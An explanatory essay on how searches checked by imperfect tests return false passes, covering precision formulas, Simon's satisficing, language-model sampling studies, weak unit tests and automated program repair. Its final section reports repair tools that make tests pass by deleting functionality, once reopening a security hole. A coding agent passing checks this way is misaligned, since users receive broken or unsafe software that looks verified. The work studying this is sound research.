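# Stopping at an answer that passes the test, and finding the answer that was meant

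## What is the difference between passing a test and being the answer that was meant?

In computer science and decision theory, a search is a procedure that proposes possible answers to a problem and checks them until some rule ends it. People search this way for a house or a job, and computer programs do it when they play chess, fit a model to data or repair faults in other programs. The check is usually easier than testing directly for what the person cares about. A buyer cannot live in a house for ten years before she makes an offer, so she walks through it and hires a surveyor, who may find nothing wrong with a house that floods every third winter.

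A *candidate* is anything the search could return, such as a house, a program, a proof, a plan or a text. The *search space* is the set of all candidates. The *generator* is the process that proposes candidates, and it is usually far more likely to propose some than others. For example, an estate agent may show the houses on her own books first. A *test* is any check that accepts or rejects a candidate, such as unit tests, a proof checker, an AI judge or a human inspector. Many papers on AI call this a "verifier". Some searches use a *proxy score*, a graded measure that stands in for the real objective, and prefer candidates that score higher. A *stopping rule* determines when the search ends and which candidate it returns.

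An *intended answer* is a candidate that does what the person who set the task wanted. A task may have several. A *false pass* is a candidate that passes the test but is not an intended answer. Some searches have no false passes. For example, someone trying combinations on a locked suitcase wants the lock to open, and the test is whether it opens. Most searches do have false passes, including these four.

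| Search | Candidate | Generator | Test or proxy score | Usual stopping point | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from a chemical library | A compound | Independent random draws | Binding strength in a laboratory dish | The first compound above a threshold | A drug that helps patients |
| Evolutionary search for a walking robot | A body and a gait | Mutation and recombination of the best designs so far | Distance covered in a simulator | A fixed number of generations | A robot that walks on real ground |
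| Training a neural network | One setting of all the network's weights | Small changes to the weights that lower the error | Error on a set of examples | The point where the error stops falling | A network that is right on the inputs it meets in use |
| A coding agent (an AI system that edits a program, runs it and edits again) | A version of the program | The agent's next edit | The project's unit tests | The first version that passes them all | A program that does what the user asked, including in cases no test covers |

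The proposals are independent of the checks only in random sampling. In the other three searches, the test or score helps end the search and also influences later proposals through the results for earlier candidates.

Machine learning courses teach the ideas in the neural-network row under other names. Wesleyan University's *Learning as search*, a lecture on supervised learning, lists a hypothesis space (the functions the algorithm searches over), a learning algorithm, and a loss function or evaluation metric. The last item covers both how to measure success and what drives learning. Using one number for both is convenient, but that number is still a stand-in for how well the network will do in use.

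### Three switches and a light

*Learning From Data* (Abu Mostafa, 2012), a machine-learning textbook, uses a search space small enough to list in full. The candidates are Boolean functions that take three inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of inputs, and each function assigns one output to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions. The textbook gives the correct output for five of the combinations and leaves the other three open.

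Suppose three switches control the light in a stairwell, and the electrician wants the light to change whenever any one switch is flipped. The intended answer is then the parity function, which turns the light on when an odd number of switches are up. This function matches the textbook's five rows, but so does a different function that turns the light on when exactly one switch is up.

| Switches (1 = up) | In the test? | Parity (intended) | Exactly one up |
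|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | off | off |
| 001 | yes | on | on |
| 010 | yes | on | on |
| 011 | yes | off | off |
| 100 | yes | on | on |
| 101 | no | off | off |
| 110 | no | off | off |
| 111 | no | on | off |

Any function with the right outputs on the five tested rows passes the test, whatever its outputs on the other three. There are 2³ = 8 such functions. One is parity, and the other seven are false passes. The "exactly one up" function is wrong only when all three switches are up, so a family could live with that wiring for weeks before noticing. Another of the seven is wrong on all three untested rows.

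The *false-pass rate*, written f, is the share of wrong candidates that the test accepts. Here it is 7 out of 255, or 2.7%. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are intended answers. Even with this low false-pass rate, precision is only one in eight if the generator makes all 256 functions equally likely. Precision depends on the generator as well as the test, so a generator that proposed parity more often would raise it with the same five rows. *Coverage* is the chance that at least one of N candidates is an intended answer, whether or not the search returns that one. For N independent, equally likely draws, it is 1 − (255/256)ᴺ, or 7.5% for 20 draws and 63% for 256.

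Abu Mostafa argues that if the target is really unknown, even a clever searcher cannot work out from the five rows which of the eight functions is the right one. Any guess at the three open rows agrees with one of the eight functions on all three rows, with three functions on two rows, with three on one row, and with one on none, so every guess does equally well on average. The textbook then makes a weaker claim, that good results on the checked inputs make good results elsewhere likely if the checked inputs are a random sample from the same distribution as the inputs that matter later. This doesn't apply to the stairwell test, because its five rows are the first five in counting order.

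Testing more rows rules out more functions. In *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture at Purdue University, Chan (2020) fills in a sixth row of the same example, which leaves four functions. Each further row halves the number again, so parity is the only function left once all eight rows are tested. That takes a minute for three switches, but thirty switches would require more than a billion rows.

*Supervised Machine Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a kind of learning that aims to identify all the hypotheses consistent with the examples, without picking one. Applied to the stairwell, it would accurately return all eight functions, but the electrician would still have to choose one to wire.

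### When to stop

Under the *first-pass rule*, the search stops at the first candidate that passes the test. In the stairwell example, 8 of the 256 functions pass, so the search takes 32 draws on average if every function is equally likely to be drawn. Continuing until it drew parity itself would take 256 draws on average, and the searcher would need some way to recognise parity.

*Best-of-N* draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The score can be the number of tested rows that a function gets right, from 0 to 5. With N = 20, there is a 47% chance that at least one candidate gets all five tested rows right. Otherwise, best-of-N still returns a function, but one that is wrong on at least one tested row.

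An exhaustive search rates every candidate in the space and returns the one with the top score. In the stairwell example, it rates all 256 functions and finds eight tied at five out of five. The score can't break the tie, so even though this rule takes the most computation, it has only a one-in-eight chance of returning the intended function. Finer scores in larger spaces seldom tie at the top, but they are subject to Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or programs select hard on it.

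Exhaustive search is pure *maximising*, which means choosing the highest-scoring option the searcher can reach. Best-of-N maximises within a batch. The first-pass rule is a form of *satisficing*, or accepting any option that reaches a set level instead of looking for the best.

### Simon's satisficer

The idea of satisficing comes from the American economist Herbert Simon, who set out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) to replace "economic man", the figure in economic theory who knows his alternatives, ranks every outcome and calculates which choice is best. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations, or could, when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a much simpler pay-off with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Psychologists call the boundary between them an *aspiration level*. In Simon's example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable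 price. Offers arrive one at a time, and he takes the first that is high enough.

The verb "satisfice" appears in a 1956 sequel. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon credited the two papers with the first steps towards a formal account. He described satisficing as a stopping rule in which searchers form an aspiration about how good an alternative to find, and stop searching once they find one that meets it.

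Simon himself asked why a seller should treat $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory when $25,000 is the better price. Among other replies, he said that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and that the two-valued pay-off can be a fair approximation where extra money adds less and less satisfaction. In an appendix he derived the best acceptance price for each day, which equals the price the seller can expect on average if he waits and sets his later acceptance prices optimally. Computing it requires almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers. A seller without that information starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in.

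Looking for a good answer instead of the best one can save a lot of effort. Simon tried his procedure for this on two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 to find a good move.

All this carries over to a search with a test, except for the assumption that the aspiration level measures the goal itself. The house seller sets his level in money, which is what he values. Once an offer reaches that level, he has what he wanted, and Simon could say that a chooser in this position is certain he cannot improve his choice by gathering more information. The electrician sets the level at matching five rows of a table. A function that matches them has a one-in-eight chance of being right, and checking a sixth row could improve the choice considerably. Both searches stop when an option reaches the level, but false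 passes can occur in the electrician's search because his level measures a stand-in for the goal.

Simon's chess player also uses a substitute test, but a safe one. The player looks for positions that are "clearly won", which are a subset of the positions that are in fact won. A player using this test may overlook a winning move that is hard to read and so spend more effort, but a move that survives a full check of the replies does win. The five-row test errs in the opposite direction, because it always accepts parity but also accepts seven wrong functions.

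In Simon's account, aspiration levels rise when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and fall when they are scarce, which tends to ensure that a satisfactory alternative exists. If the house seller lowers his level, he accepts less money and knows how much less. The loss is harder to see when the level is set on a test that stands in for the intended answer. If the electrician accepted any function that got at least four of the five rows right, 48 functions would pass instead of eight, and still only one of them would be the one intended.

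Simon saw people use stand-ins for a goal when he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934–35. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds together. As Simon recalled in the lecture, the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the objectives but quarrelled over how to divide money between physical upkeep and play supervision. Nobody could measure how much a dollar spent on either contributed to the shared objective. So the public works administrator judged by how well the playground served as a physical facility, a patch of green in a crowded city, and the recreation administrator judged by how well it served as a place where children play under adult guidance. Simon concluded more generally that when people cannot connect a goal to their actions, they judge by subordinate goals that they can connect, and that the original goal does not determine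 a single set of subordinate goals.

The lecture lists two separate ways to make a hard decision manageable. One is to look for satisfactory choices, and the other is to replace abstract goals with measurable subgoals. A coding agent that stops when the unit tests pass does both at once. Each is sensible alone, but together they allow a search to meet its own stopping rule with a result nobody wanted.

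### Three ways to miss

The intended answer may be missing from the search space. Suppose the electrician has only components for which raising a switch can never turn the light off. Twenty of the 256 functions meet this restriction, and parity is not among them. None of the twenty passes the test either, because raising the middle switch in row 001 gives row 011, where the light has to go off. The search therefore tries all twenty and finds no answer.

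The search may also end before it reaches the intended answer. A search limited to 20 random draws from the full space has a 7.5% chance of drawing parity, and 53% of such searches find no function that passes. A test that wrongly rejects intended answers has a similar effect, because the search skips the right candidate and continues until its budget runs out.

The search may instead end at a function that passes the test but isn't the one that was meant. If the search stops at the first pass, with no limit on draws and all functions equally likely, this happens seven times in eight.

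The causes can overlap. A space that holds only functions with the light on in at most three rows has 93 members. It excludes parity, which has the light on in four. Only one member, the "exactly one up" function, passes the five-row test. Every search of this space that runs long enough will return that function, and neither more draws nor a different stopping rule can help. Adding row 111 to the test would show that the function is wrong, but the electrician would need a larger space to find parity.

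These two failures look different to the user, so it matters which one has happened. A coding agent that isn't allowed to edit the file containing the fault, or that runs out of time, normally returns a program with failing tests, so the user knows there is work left to do. An agent that stops at a false pass returns a program that passes every test, and the user learns of the fault later, from an input that no test covered.

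## Why is the first answer that passes so often the wrong one?

In the stairwell example, the first function that passes the test is wrong seven times in eight. Wrong functions outnumber parity by 255 to 1, and although the test rejects most of them, the few that pass still outnumber parity. The same thing can happen in any search where intended answers are rare, and a short formula gives the size of the effect.

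Let p be the chance that a draw from the generator is an intended answer, t the share of intended answers that the test accepts, and f the false-pass rate. A draw is right and passes with probability tp. It is wrong and passes with probability f(1 − p). The chance that a draw passes at all is the sum of the two, s = tp + f(1 − p), so

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

Searching for longer makes a pass more likely but doesn't change the precision. For the first pass to come on draw k, the test has to reject the first k − 1 candidates, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹, and then accept the next one. That factor is the same whether the accepted candidate is right or wrong, so it cancels from the precision. The first-pass rule therefore returns a draw from the generator conditioned on acceptance, whether the pass comes on draw 1 or draw 1,000.

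Suppose 1% of candidate answers are right (p = 0.01), and the test passes every right answer (t = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). Out of 10,000 draws, 100 are right and all of them pass. The other 9,900 are wrong, and 495 of them pass. Precision, the share of passing answers that are right, is 100/595, or 17%, even though the test catches 95% of wrong answers. For the same reason, most positive results in screening for a rare disease can come from healthy people.

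The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that a passing answer is right equal the odds before the test, p/(1 − p), times t/f. With p = 0.01, even odds require a false-pass rate of about 1%, and 90% precision requires about 0.11%, meaning the test passes about one wrong candidate in 890. A better generator helps about as much as a stricter test. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 lifts precision from 17% to 69%, and cutting f to a tenth lifts it to 67%. If the test stays the same, precision falls when intended answers become rarer among the candidates, which may happen when the search space grows.

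### Coverage rises while success levels off

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studies how to divide a computing budget between generating candidates and checking them. His Proposition 1 gives the chance that a search with up to N draws returns an intended answer. For a single generator it is

success = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor is the precision, and the second is the chance that at least one of the N candidates passes. As N grows, success rises towards a limit of tp/s. Iyengar derives the formula for a searcher who draws all N candidates and then picks at random among those that passed. In the proof, he assigns each candidate a random arrival time. Picking at random among the passes is then the same as taking the first one to arrive, so the formula also covers the first-pass rule.

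These are the values for the task with p = 0.01, t = 1 and f = 0.05. Coverage counts all N candidates, including those that a search would never reach if it stopped at the first candidate that passes.

| Draws allowed (N) | Coverage | Chance that something passes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 45.9% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 95.3% | 16.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
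| 500 | 99.3% | 100% | 16.8% |

With 100 draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate is an intended answer. But the search stops at the first candidate that passes, which comes on draw 17 on average, and that candidate is an intended answer only one time in six.

False passes do little harm in short searches. Iyengar shows that they lower the chance of success by at most N × f, where N is the number of draws and f is the rate at which the test passes wrong candidates, compared with a test that accepts the same right answers and no wrong ones. If a test passes one wrong candidate in 10,000, false passes lower the chance of success in a search of 100 draws by at most one percentage point. They could lower it much more over a million draws.

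The gap between coverage and success is large in practice. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had language models answer each problem up to 10,000 times. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 mathematics word problems from the MATH dataset. Its coverage, the share of problems it answered correctly at least once, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. The researchers then tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote and with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the success rate of the most improved method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. None of these methods returns the first answer that passes a test, and majority voting has its own weakness, because an answer that turns up once in 1,000 samples can't win. But they also failed to return right answers that were among the samples.

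Tests also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues checked the tests in CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems, and found that for 35 of 122 problems they rejected at least one solution the dataset lists as correct. Such rejections lower t, which reduces precision as long as f is above zero. In the example, halving t takes precision from 17% to 9%. A lower t also hurts searches with few attempts. Iyengar studied an AI agent that repaired real faults in open-source software, with a language model judging each repair. With one attempt per fault, the agent repaired 32.5% of the faults without the judge and 25.1% when the judge could reject a repair, because the agent could not try again after a rejection.

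If the test can only accept or reject, drawing more candidates after the first pass gives the searcher no reason to prefer one accepted candidate to another. Stopping early is therefore not the only cause of wrong answers, and getting better ones requires a better test or a better generator. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, stopping at the first pass matched the success of using the whole budget on each task, while using 5–25% less of it.

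### Why a late pass deserves less trust

If precision doesn't depend on the draw number, a pass on draw 51 of a given task is as trustworthy as a pass on draw 1. But across a batch of tasks, late passes are usually less trustworthy than early ones, because some tasks are harder than others and a long run of rejections is evidence that the task is hard.

Suppose half the tasks in a batch are easy, with a probability p = 0.5 that a draw is right, and half are hard, with p = 0.001. The test accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. On an easy task, 51% of draws pass and 98% of the passes are right. On a hard task, 2.1% of draws pass and only 4.8% of the passes are right. The person running the searches doesn't know which tasks are hard.

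| Draw on which the first pass comes | Share of tasks still unfinished before that draw that are hard | Chance that the pass is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 94% |
| 2 | 67% | 91% |
| 5 | 94% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 9% |
| 51 | almost 100% | 5% |

Each draw finishes about half of the remaining easy tasks and very few of the hard ones. By draw 10, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, so a pass at that point is about as likely to be correct as any pass on a hard task. The draws are independent, so precision changes only because the mix of remaining tasks does.

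Real tasks are about this uneven in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of the problems at least once. Using the solve rate measured for each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Mining or Synthesis?*, a paper on training models to reason about mathematics. They assume that the test accepts every right answer, that f is the same on every task, and that before the first draw p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under these assumptions, the later the first pass comes, the more likely it is to be false, because each rejection lowers the estimate of p, and a lower p means lower precision.

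This result depends heavily on the assumption about f. Suppose instead that every task has p = 0.01, but half the tasks have a lax test with f = 0.2 and half have a strict one with f = 0.001. A pass on the first draw is then right 9% of the time, and a first pass on draw 51 is right 91% of the time. A lax test would almost certainly have passed an answer by then, so a late pass probably comes from a strict one. Whether late passes are more or less likely to be right than early ones depends on whether task difficulty or test quality varies more in practice.

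Rao and colleagues also checked the prediction on real answers. They had Qwen3-8B, another small open model, try mathematics problems up to eight times each, and a program accepted every response whose final answer matched the reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model took to pass, and drew 100 accepted responses at random from each group. Three people with mathematics doctorates graded these, one grader per response, without knowing which group it came from.

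| Attempts needed for a pass | False passes according to human graders |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 responses in a group, each figure has a standard error of four or five points. The rise from 28% to 35% could easily be chance, but the rise to 49% is hard to explain by chance. The first group leaves out problems where both of the first two responses passed, which are presumably the easiest, so 28% probably overstates the rate for early passes in general. The graders saw a sample of all the passes in each group, not only the first pass on each problem. That shouldn't matter much if the explanation above is right, because on a single problem a first pass is no better or worse than a later one.

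Two language models graded 1,000 responses from each group. They ranked the groups in the same order as the mathematicians did, but with much lower rates of false passes. One model's rates were 11.8%, 18.4% and 24.4%, and the other's were 6.7%, 9.5% and 12.6%. Anyone who relied on these models would have estimated the problem at less than half the size the mathematicians found.

A false pass in this experiment can have a correct final answer. Rao and colleagues' examples include responses that reach the expected number through nonsense, and a problem whose reference answer leaves out half of what the question asked for. Such cases are less common on easier material. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 matching answers to grade-school problems from the GSM8K set and judged over 90% of it sound. The pattern is the same, though, with sound reasoning less common on harder problems.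 All 30 answers they read from the easiest problems had sound reasoning, compared with 11 of 15 from the problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time. Three of the other four matched a reference answer that was itself wrong.

### Tests that miss things in code

False passes are easy to overlook in software, because researchers often use the same tests to choose a program and to grade it. When Brown and colleagues sampled 250 answers from a model instead of one, the share of software faults it repaired rose from 15.9% to 56%. The best single-attempt system at the time repaired 43%. But the project's own tests were used both to choose the repairs and to score them, so a wrong repair that passed counted as a success.

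In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises with a few tests each. Other researchers had extended these into HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues let the search use only the original tests, then used the extended tests to grade the programs that passed. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They counted a program as right if it passed every test, so if the extended tests also miss some faults, the true precision is lower than their figures.

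One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B, one of the weaker models, did this but also cut every number down to a whole number, so 2.5 would become 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended tests, which included decimals. Other programs passed the original tests but failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

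Weaker models had a larger share of false passes. The pattern held on both sets of exercises and across several families of models, from Cohere's Command models to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of 150 exercises in HumanEval+ and 128 of 321 in MBPP+, fewer than 90% of the passes were correct.

This limits how much a weak model can gain by trying again. Its success rate can't exceed its precision, which is the share of its passing answers that are right. If a strong model's single attempts are right more often than that, the weak model can't catch up with any number of tries. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the models they tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o. All of these models are old now and their rankings are of historical interest, but the limit follows from the formula and applies to newer models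 as well.

Iyengar studied these exercises again in 2026, using the samples that Stroebl and colleagues had published, and reports that he replicated their correlation. His result seems to contradict theirs because he defines "false positive rate" differently. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of passing programs that are wrong (1 minus precision), which falls as models get stronger. Iyengar uses it for f, the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises. On HumanEval+, f was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between f and single-attempt accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval+ and 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP+.

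Both findings can hold at once. For example, a weak model that is right 10% of the time with f = 1.5% would have a precision of 88%, while a strong one that is right 85% of the time with f = 31% would have a precision of 95%. The strong model's mistakes pass the tests 20 times as often, probably because they are small slips in programs that mostly work, but it makes so few mistakes that its passing answers are still more likely to be right. So f depends on both the test and the generator. A false-pass rate measured on last year's model may be far too low for this year's, and Iyengar advises measuring it again whenever the generator changes.

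He found that this is partly avoidable when the test is a score with an adjustable pass mark, which unit tests don't have. With a fixed mark, wrong mathematics answers from the larger of two Llama models passed more often than those from the smaller one under 16 of 19 reward models. When he set the mark separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give.

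Some test sets let fewer wrong programs pass than HumanEval's does. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests against the example tests that contestants can see, and then against the full set. On most problems, no wrong program passed the visible tests, although a few problems had high false-pass rates. Success was limited mainly because the models never solved most of the problems.

### How many attempts are worth making

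So far we have counted a false pass the same as no answer, but it is often worse, because somebody installs the faulty program. Let c be the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, and let a search that finds nothing score zero. Another draw is then worth making only if a pass on that draw would have a chance above c/(1 + c) of being right. If we ignore computing time and every task is equally hard, that chance never changes, so the searcher should either continue until something passes or not start. If tasks differ and later passes are less likely to be right, there is a best point to give up.

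In the batch of half easy and half hard tasks, a searcher should give up after five draws if c = 1 and after three if c = 4. Once a wrong answer does 17 times as much harm as a right one does good, even a pass on the first draw is too risky, and the searcher should not try at all. Going from five draws to an unlimited number raises the share of tasks with a right answer only from 48% to 51%, while the share with a wrong answer rises from 6% to 49%.

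Stroebl and colleagues ran the same calculation on real programs. For each HumanEval exercise, they took 200 programs from a model, shuffled them 1,000 times, and recorded whether the first program to pass the tests among the first K was correct. A correct program scored 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and the score was 0 if none passed. With a penalty of 4, the best K was five or fewer for all four models they show from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, and with high enough penalties it was zero.

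They also fitted a simple model of easy and hard tasks to the results for Llama 3.1 8B. In the fit, 58% of exercises are easy and Llama gets them right 87% of the time, while the rest are hard and it gets 13% right. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. With these numbers, the first program to pass is right 84% of the time if it was the first one drawn, 58% if it was the second and 42% if it was the third. The decline is much faster than in the half-and-half example because the tests are much weaker.

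For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of false passes rose much more gradually with K, and the best number of attempts was higher when a false pass did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues say they couldn't find an intuitive reason for the difference. One possible reason is that exercises differ in the quality of their tests as well as in difficulty, and for some models the two effects may partly cancel out.

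### What the formula takes for granted

Iyengar's result assumes that, on a given task, the draws are independent and come from the same generator, and that the test stays the same. Mild departures from these conditions may not matter. An electrician who crosses off each function after trying it, so that no draw repeats, still has a one-in-eight chance that the first function to pass is parity. Other departures could matter more. Language models tend to produce near-copies of earlier answers, and Iyengar warns that his formula doesn't model this and may be biased by it when N is large. A searcher that uses earlier failures to edit its next candidate is no longer drawing from a fixed generator, and its precision can rise or fall as it learns about the task or the test.

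Running an unreliable judge several times and multiplying the error rates together works only if its mistakes are independent. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 MATH problems were accepted by at least six out of eight AI judges.

A test with f = 0 would remove the ceiling. Every answer that passes would be right, however late in the search it came, so precision would be 100%. Success would be 1 − (1 − tp)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows, as long as the generator sometimes produces a right answer that the test accepts. Wrongly rejecting some right answers would only make the search longer. On the hard tasks in the half-and-half batch, the search would take 1,000 draws on average and return an intended answer. With the 2% test, it stops after about 48 draws, usually with a wrong answer.

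Proof checkers, programs that confirm each step of a proof written in a formal language, come close to this. Stroebl and colleagues treat them as having no false passes. When Brown and colleagues had models write proofs in one such language, Lean, every gain in coverage was also a gain in success, because the checker could pick out a single valid proof among thousands of failures. But the checker only guarantees that a proof is valid for the theorem as written in Lean. If the problem was mistranslated, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

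## Does the gap grow with the size of the search space?

A larger search space lowers precision if it makes intended answers rarer among the candidates the generator proposes. Whether it does depends on whether "size" means the number of candidates that exist, the number the search tries, or how widely the generator spreads its proposals.

On a given task, precision depends on how the generator divides its proposals between intended answers and wrong candidates that pass. The number of tries doesn't affect it as long as the generator and the test stay the same. The number of candidates that exist has no direct effect either, because a search can't return a candidate that its generator never proposes. There are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 keyboard characters, and a language model that writes programs could in principle produce any of them, but nearly all are gibberish that it will never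 write.

In the stairwell example, four switches give 16 combinations and 2¹⁶ functions, and five switches give 32 combinations and 2³² functions. The electrician still wants parity and still tests only the first five combinations in counting order.

| Switches | Functions | Functions that pass | Precision if all functions are equally likely | Precision if the generator proposes only functions that treat all switches alike |
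|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 8 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 2,048 | 1 in 2,048 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | about 134 million | 1 in 134 million | 1 in 8 |

The test fixes five outputs, so it always passes one function in 32. If all functions are equally likely, the search takes 32 draws on average whether there are three switches or five, so the electrician can't tell from the search that precision has fallen sharply. The passing functions also get worse with more switches, because a larger share of the rows is untested and they are wrong on half of those rows on average. A typical passing function is wrong on 19% of all rows with three switches, 34% with four and 42% with five.

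In the last column, the generator proposes only functions whose output depends on how many switches are up, not which ones. There are 64 of these for five switches. The five tested rows have zero, one or two switches up, so the outputs for three, four and five are still open, and eight functions pass. An electrician who knows that only the number of switches up matters has as many passing functions to choose from with five switches as one without that knowledge has with three, although the full space is 16 million times as large.

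### How many tests a larger space needs

More tests can make up for a larger search space. To cut the passing functions down to eight, the electrician has to test 5 rows with three switches, 13 with four and 29 with five. Each extra switch squares the number of functions but only a little more than doubles the number of tests needed, because every row tested halves the number of functions that pass.

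This still means testing nearly every row. Learning theory offers a cheaper alternative for people who can accept a small error rate. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, showed that a program can learn to predict new observations if it can efficiently find a hypothesis that fits the old ones and is nearly as short as possible. The title refers to the principle of preferring simple explanations. Kanade (2017), in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, a set of lecture notes from Oxford, gives a version that depends only on the number of hypotheses:

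m ≥ (1/e) × (ln|H| + ln(1/d)).

Here |H| is the number of candidates in the space, and m is the number of tests, each drawn at random from the situations where someone will use the answer. If m is at least this large, then with probability at least 1 − d, every candidate that passes all the tests is wrong in at most a fraction e of those situations.

A candidate with an error rate above e has a chance below 1 − e of passing one random test. Its chance of passing m of them is below (1 − e)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−em). The space holds at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them passes all m tests is below |H| × exp(−em). Setting this bound equal to d and solving for m gives the formula.

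These are the numbers of tests required for d = 0.05.

| Candidates | Tests for an error rate of at most 5% | Tests for an error rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen before the tests | 60 | 300 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 338 | 1,686 |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 615 | 3,073 |

The first row comes from a separate result in Langford (2005), *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, which applies to picking one candidate and then checking it on fresh examples. Choosing among a million candidates takes between five and six times as many tests as checking one, and choosing among a trillion takes about ten times as many. The number of tests grows slowly because each extra test multiplies the chance that a bad candidate passes them all by 0.95 or less. Fourteen extra tests at least halve that chance, which makes up for doubling the number of candidates.

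The bound holds for every candidate in the space at once, so it applies to whichever passing candidate the search returns, provided the searcher fixes the space before drawing the tests. Langford also proves that improving the bound requires extra information about the problem.

With no restriction on the candidates, the bound is useless. Kanade's example is a program that stores the answers to all the observed cases and outputs 0 for everything else, so it passes every test but has learned nothing. For thirty switches, the space of all functions is so large that the formula requires about 15 billion random tests, or 14 for each row of the table. Suppose instead that the electrician knows the light is on exactly when certain switches are up and certain others are down, but doesn't know which. Each switch must be up, must be down, or doesn't matter, so there are 3³⁰ possible functions, about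 200 trillion, and the formula requires only 720 tests.

### Mostly right and intended

Passing that many tests shows that a candidate is mostly right, but not that it is the intended answer. A function that matches the intended one except when all thirty switches are up is wrong on one row in about a billion, and it will almost certainly pass 720 random tests. The bound allows this, because an error rate of one in a billion is far below 5%. The electrician would need about 3 billion random tests for a 95% chance of catching the error. Lowering the permitted error rate requires many more additional tests than enlarging the space does. Going from a million candidates to a trillion less than doubles the number of tests, while cutting the permitted error rate from 5% to 0.01% multiplies it by 500.

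How much this matters depends on whether the space contains near misses. Suppose an unknown subset of the thirty switches is connected, and the light changes whenever anyone flips a connected switch. There are about a billion such functions, one for each subset. Any two disagree on exactly half of the rows, so a wrong one passes m random tests with probability 2⁻ᵐ. After 35 tests, there is at most a 3% chance that any wrong function has survived, so a search of this space will very probably return the intended one. A large space of ordinary programs, by contrast, contains many near misses for every task. A typical one is the program that returned the positive numbers in a list but cut 2.5 down to 2.

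The bound also depends on conditions that software tests rarely meet. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a philosophical paper on these results, lists noiseless samples and independent draws from a single distribution among these conditions. Programmers write unit tests for the cases they think of, and several tests often exercise the same few lines. A program that passes 338 unit tests may therefore be wrong in far more than 5% of the situations its users face.

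### Repair tools in small spaces

Research on automated program repair has measured the gap on real software. A repair tool takes a program with a known defect and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and tries edits until it finds one, called a patch, that makes every test pass.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the patches that other researchers had published for three repair tools. The best known was GenProg, whose developers had reported 414 patches that together repaired 55 of 105 defects. When Qi and colleagues reran the tests, only 110 of the patches passed. The original test scripts had errors, and many scripts checked only that the program exited normally, whatever its output. Of these 110 patches, five were correct, and they covered two defects.

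Of the 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to deleting something. One defect in libtiff, a library for image files, was a faulty check for numbers too large to store. The tests included a case where the check was triggered by mistake, but none where it was needed. The tools removed the check, which reopened a vulnerability that a remote attacker could use to run code on the user's machine.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement, forces a branch to go one way, or makes a function return early. For the defects where they list the size of its search space, Kali had about 700 to 1,700 candidate patches. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three. GenProg, despite its larger range of edits, found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for two.

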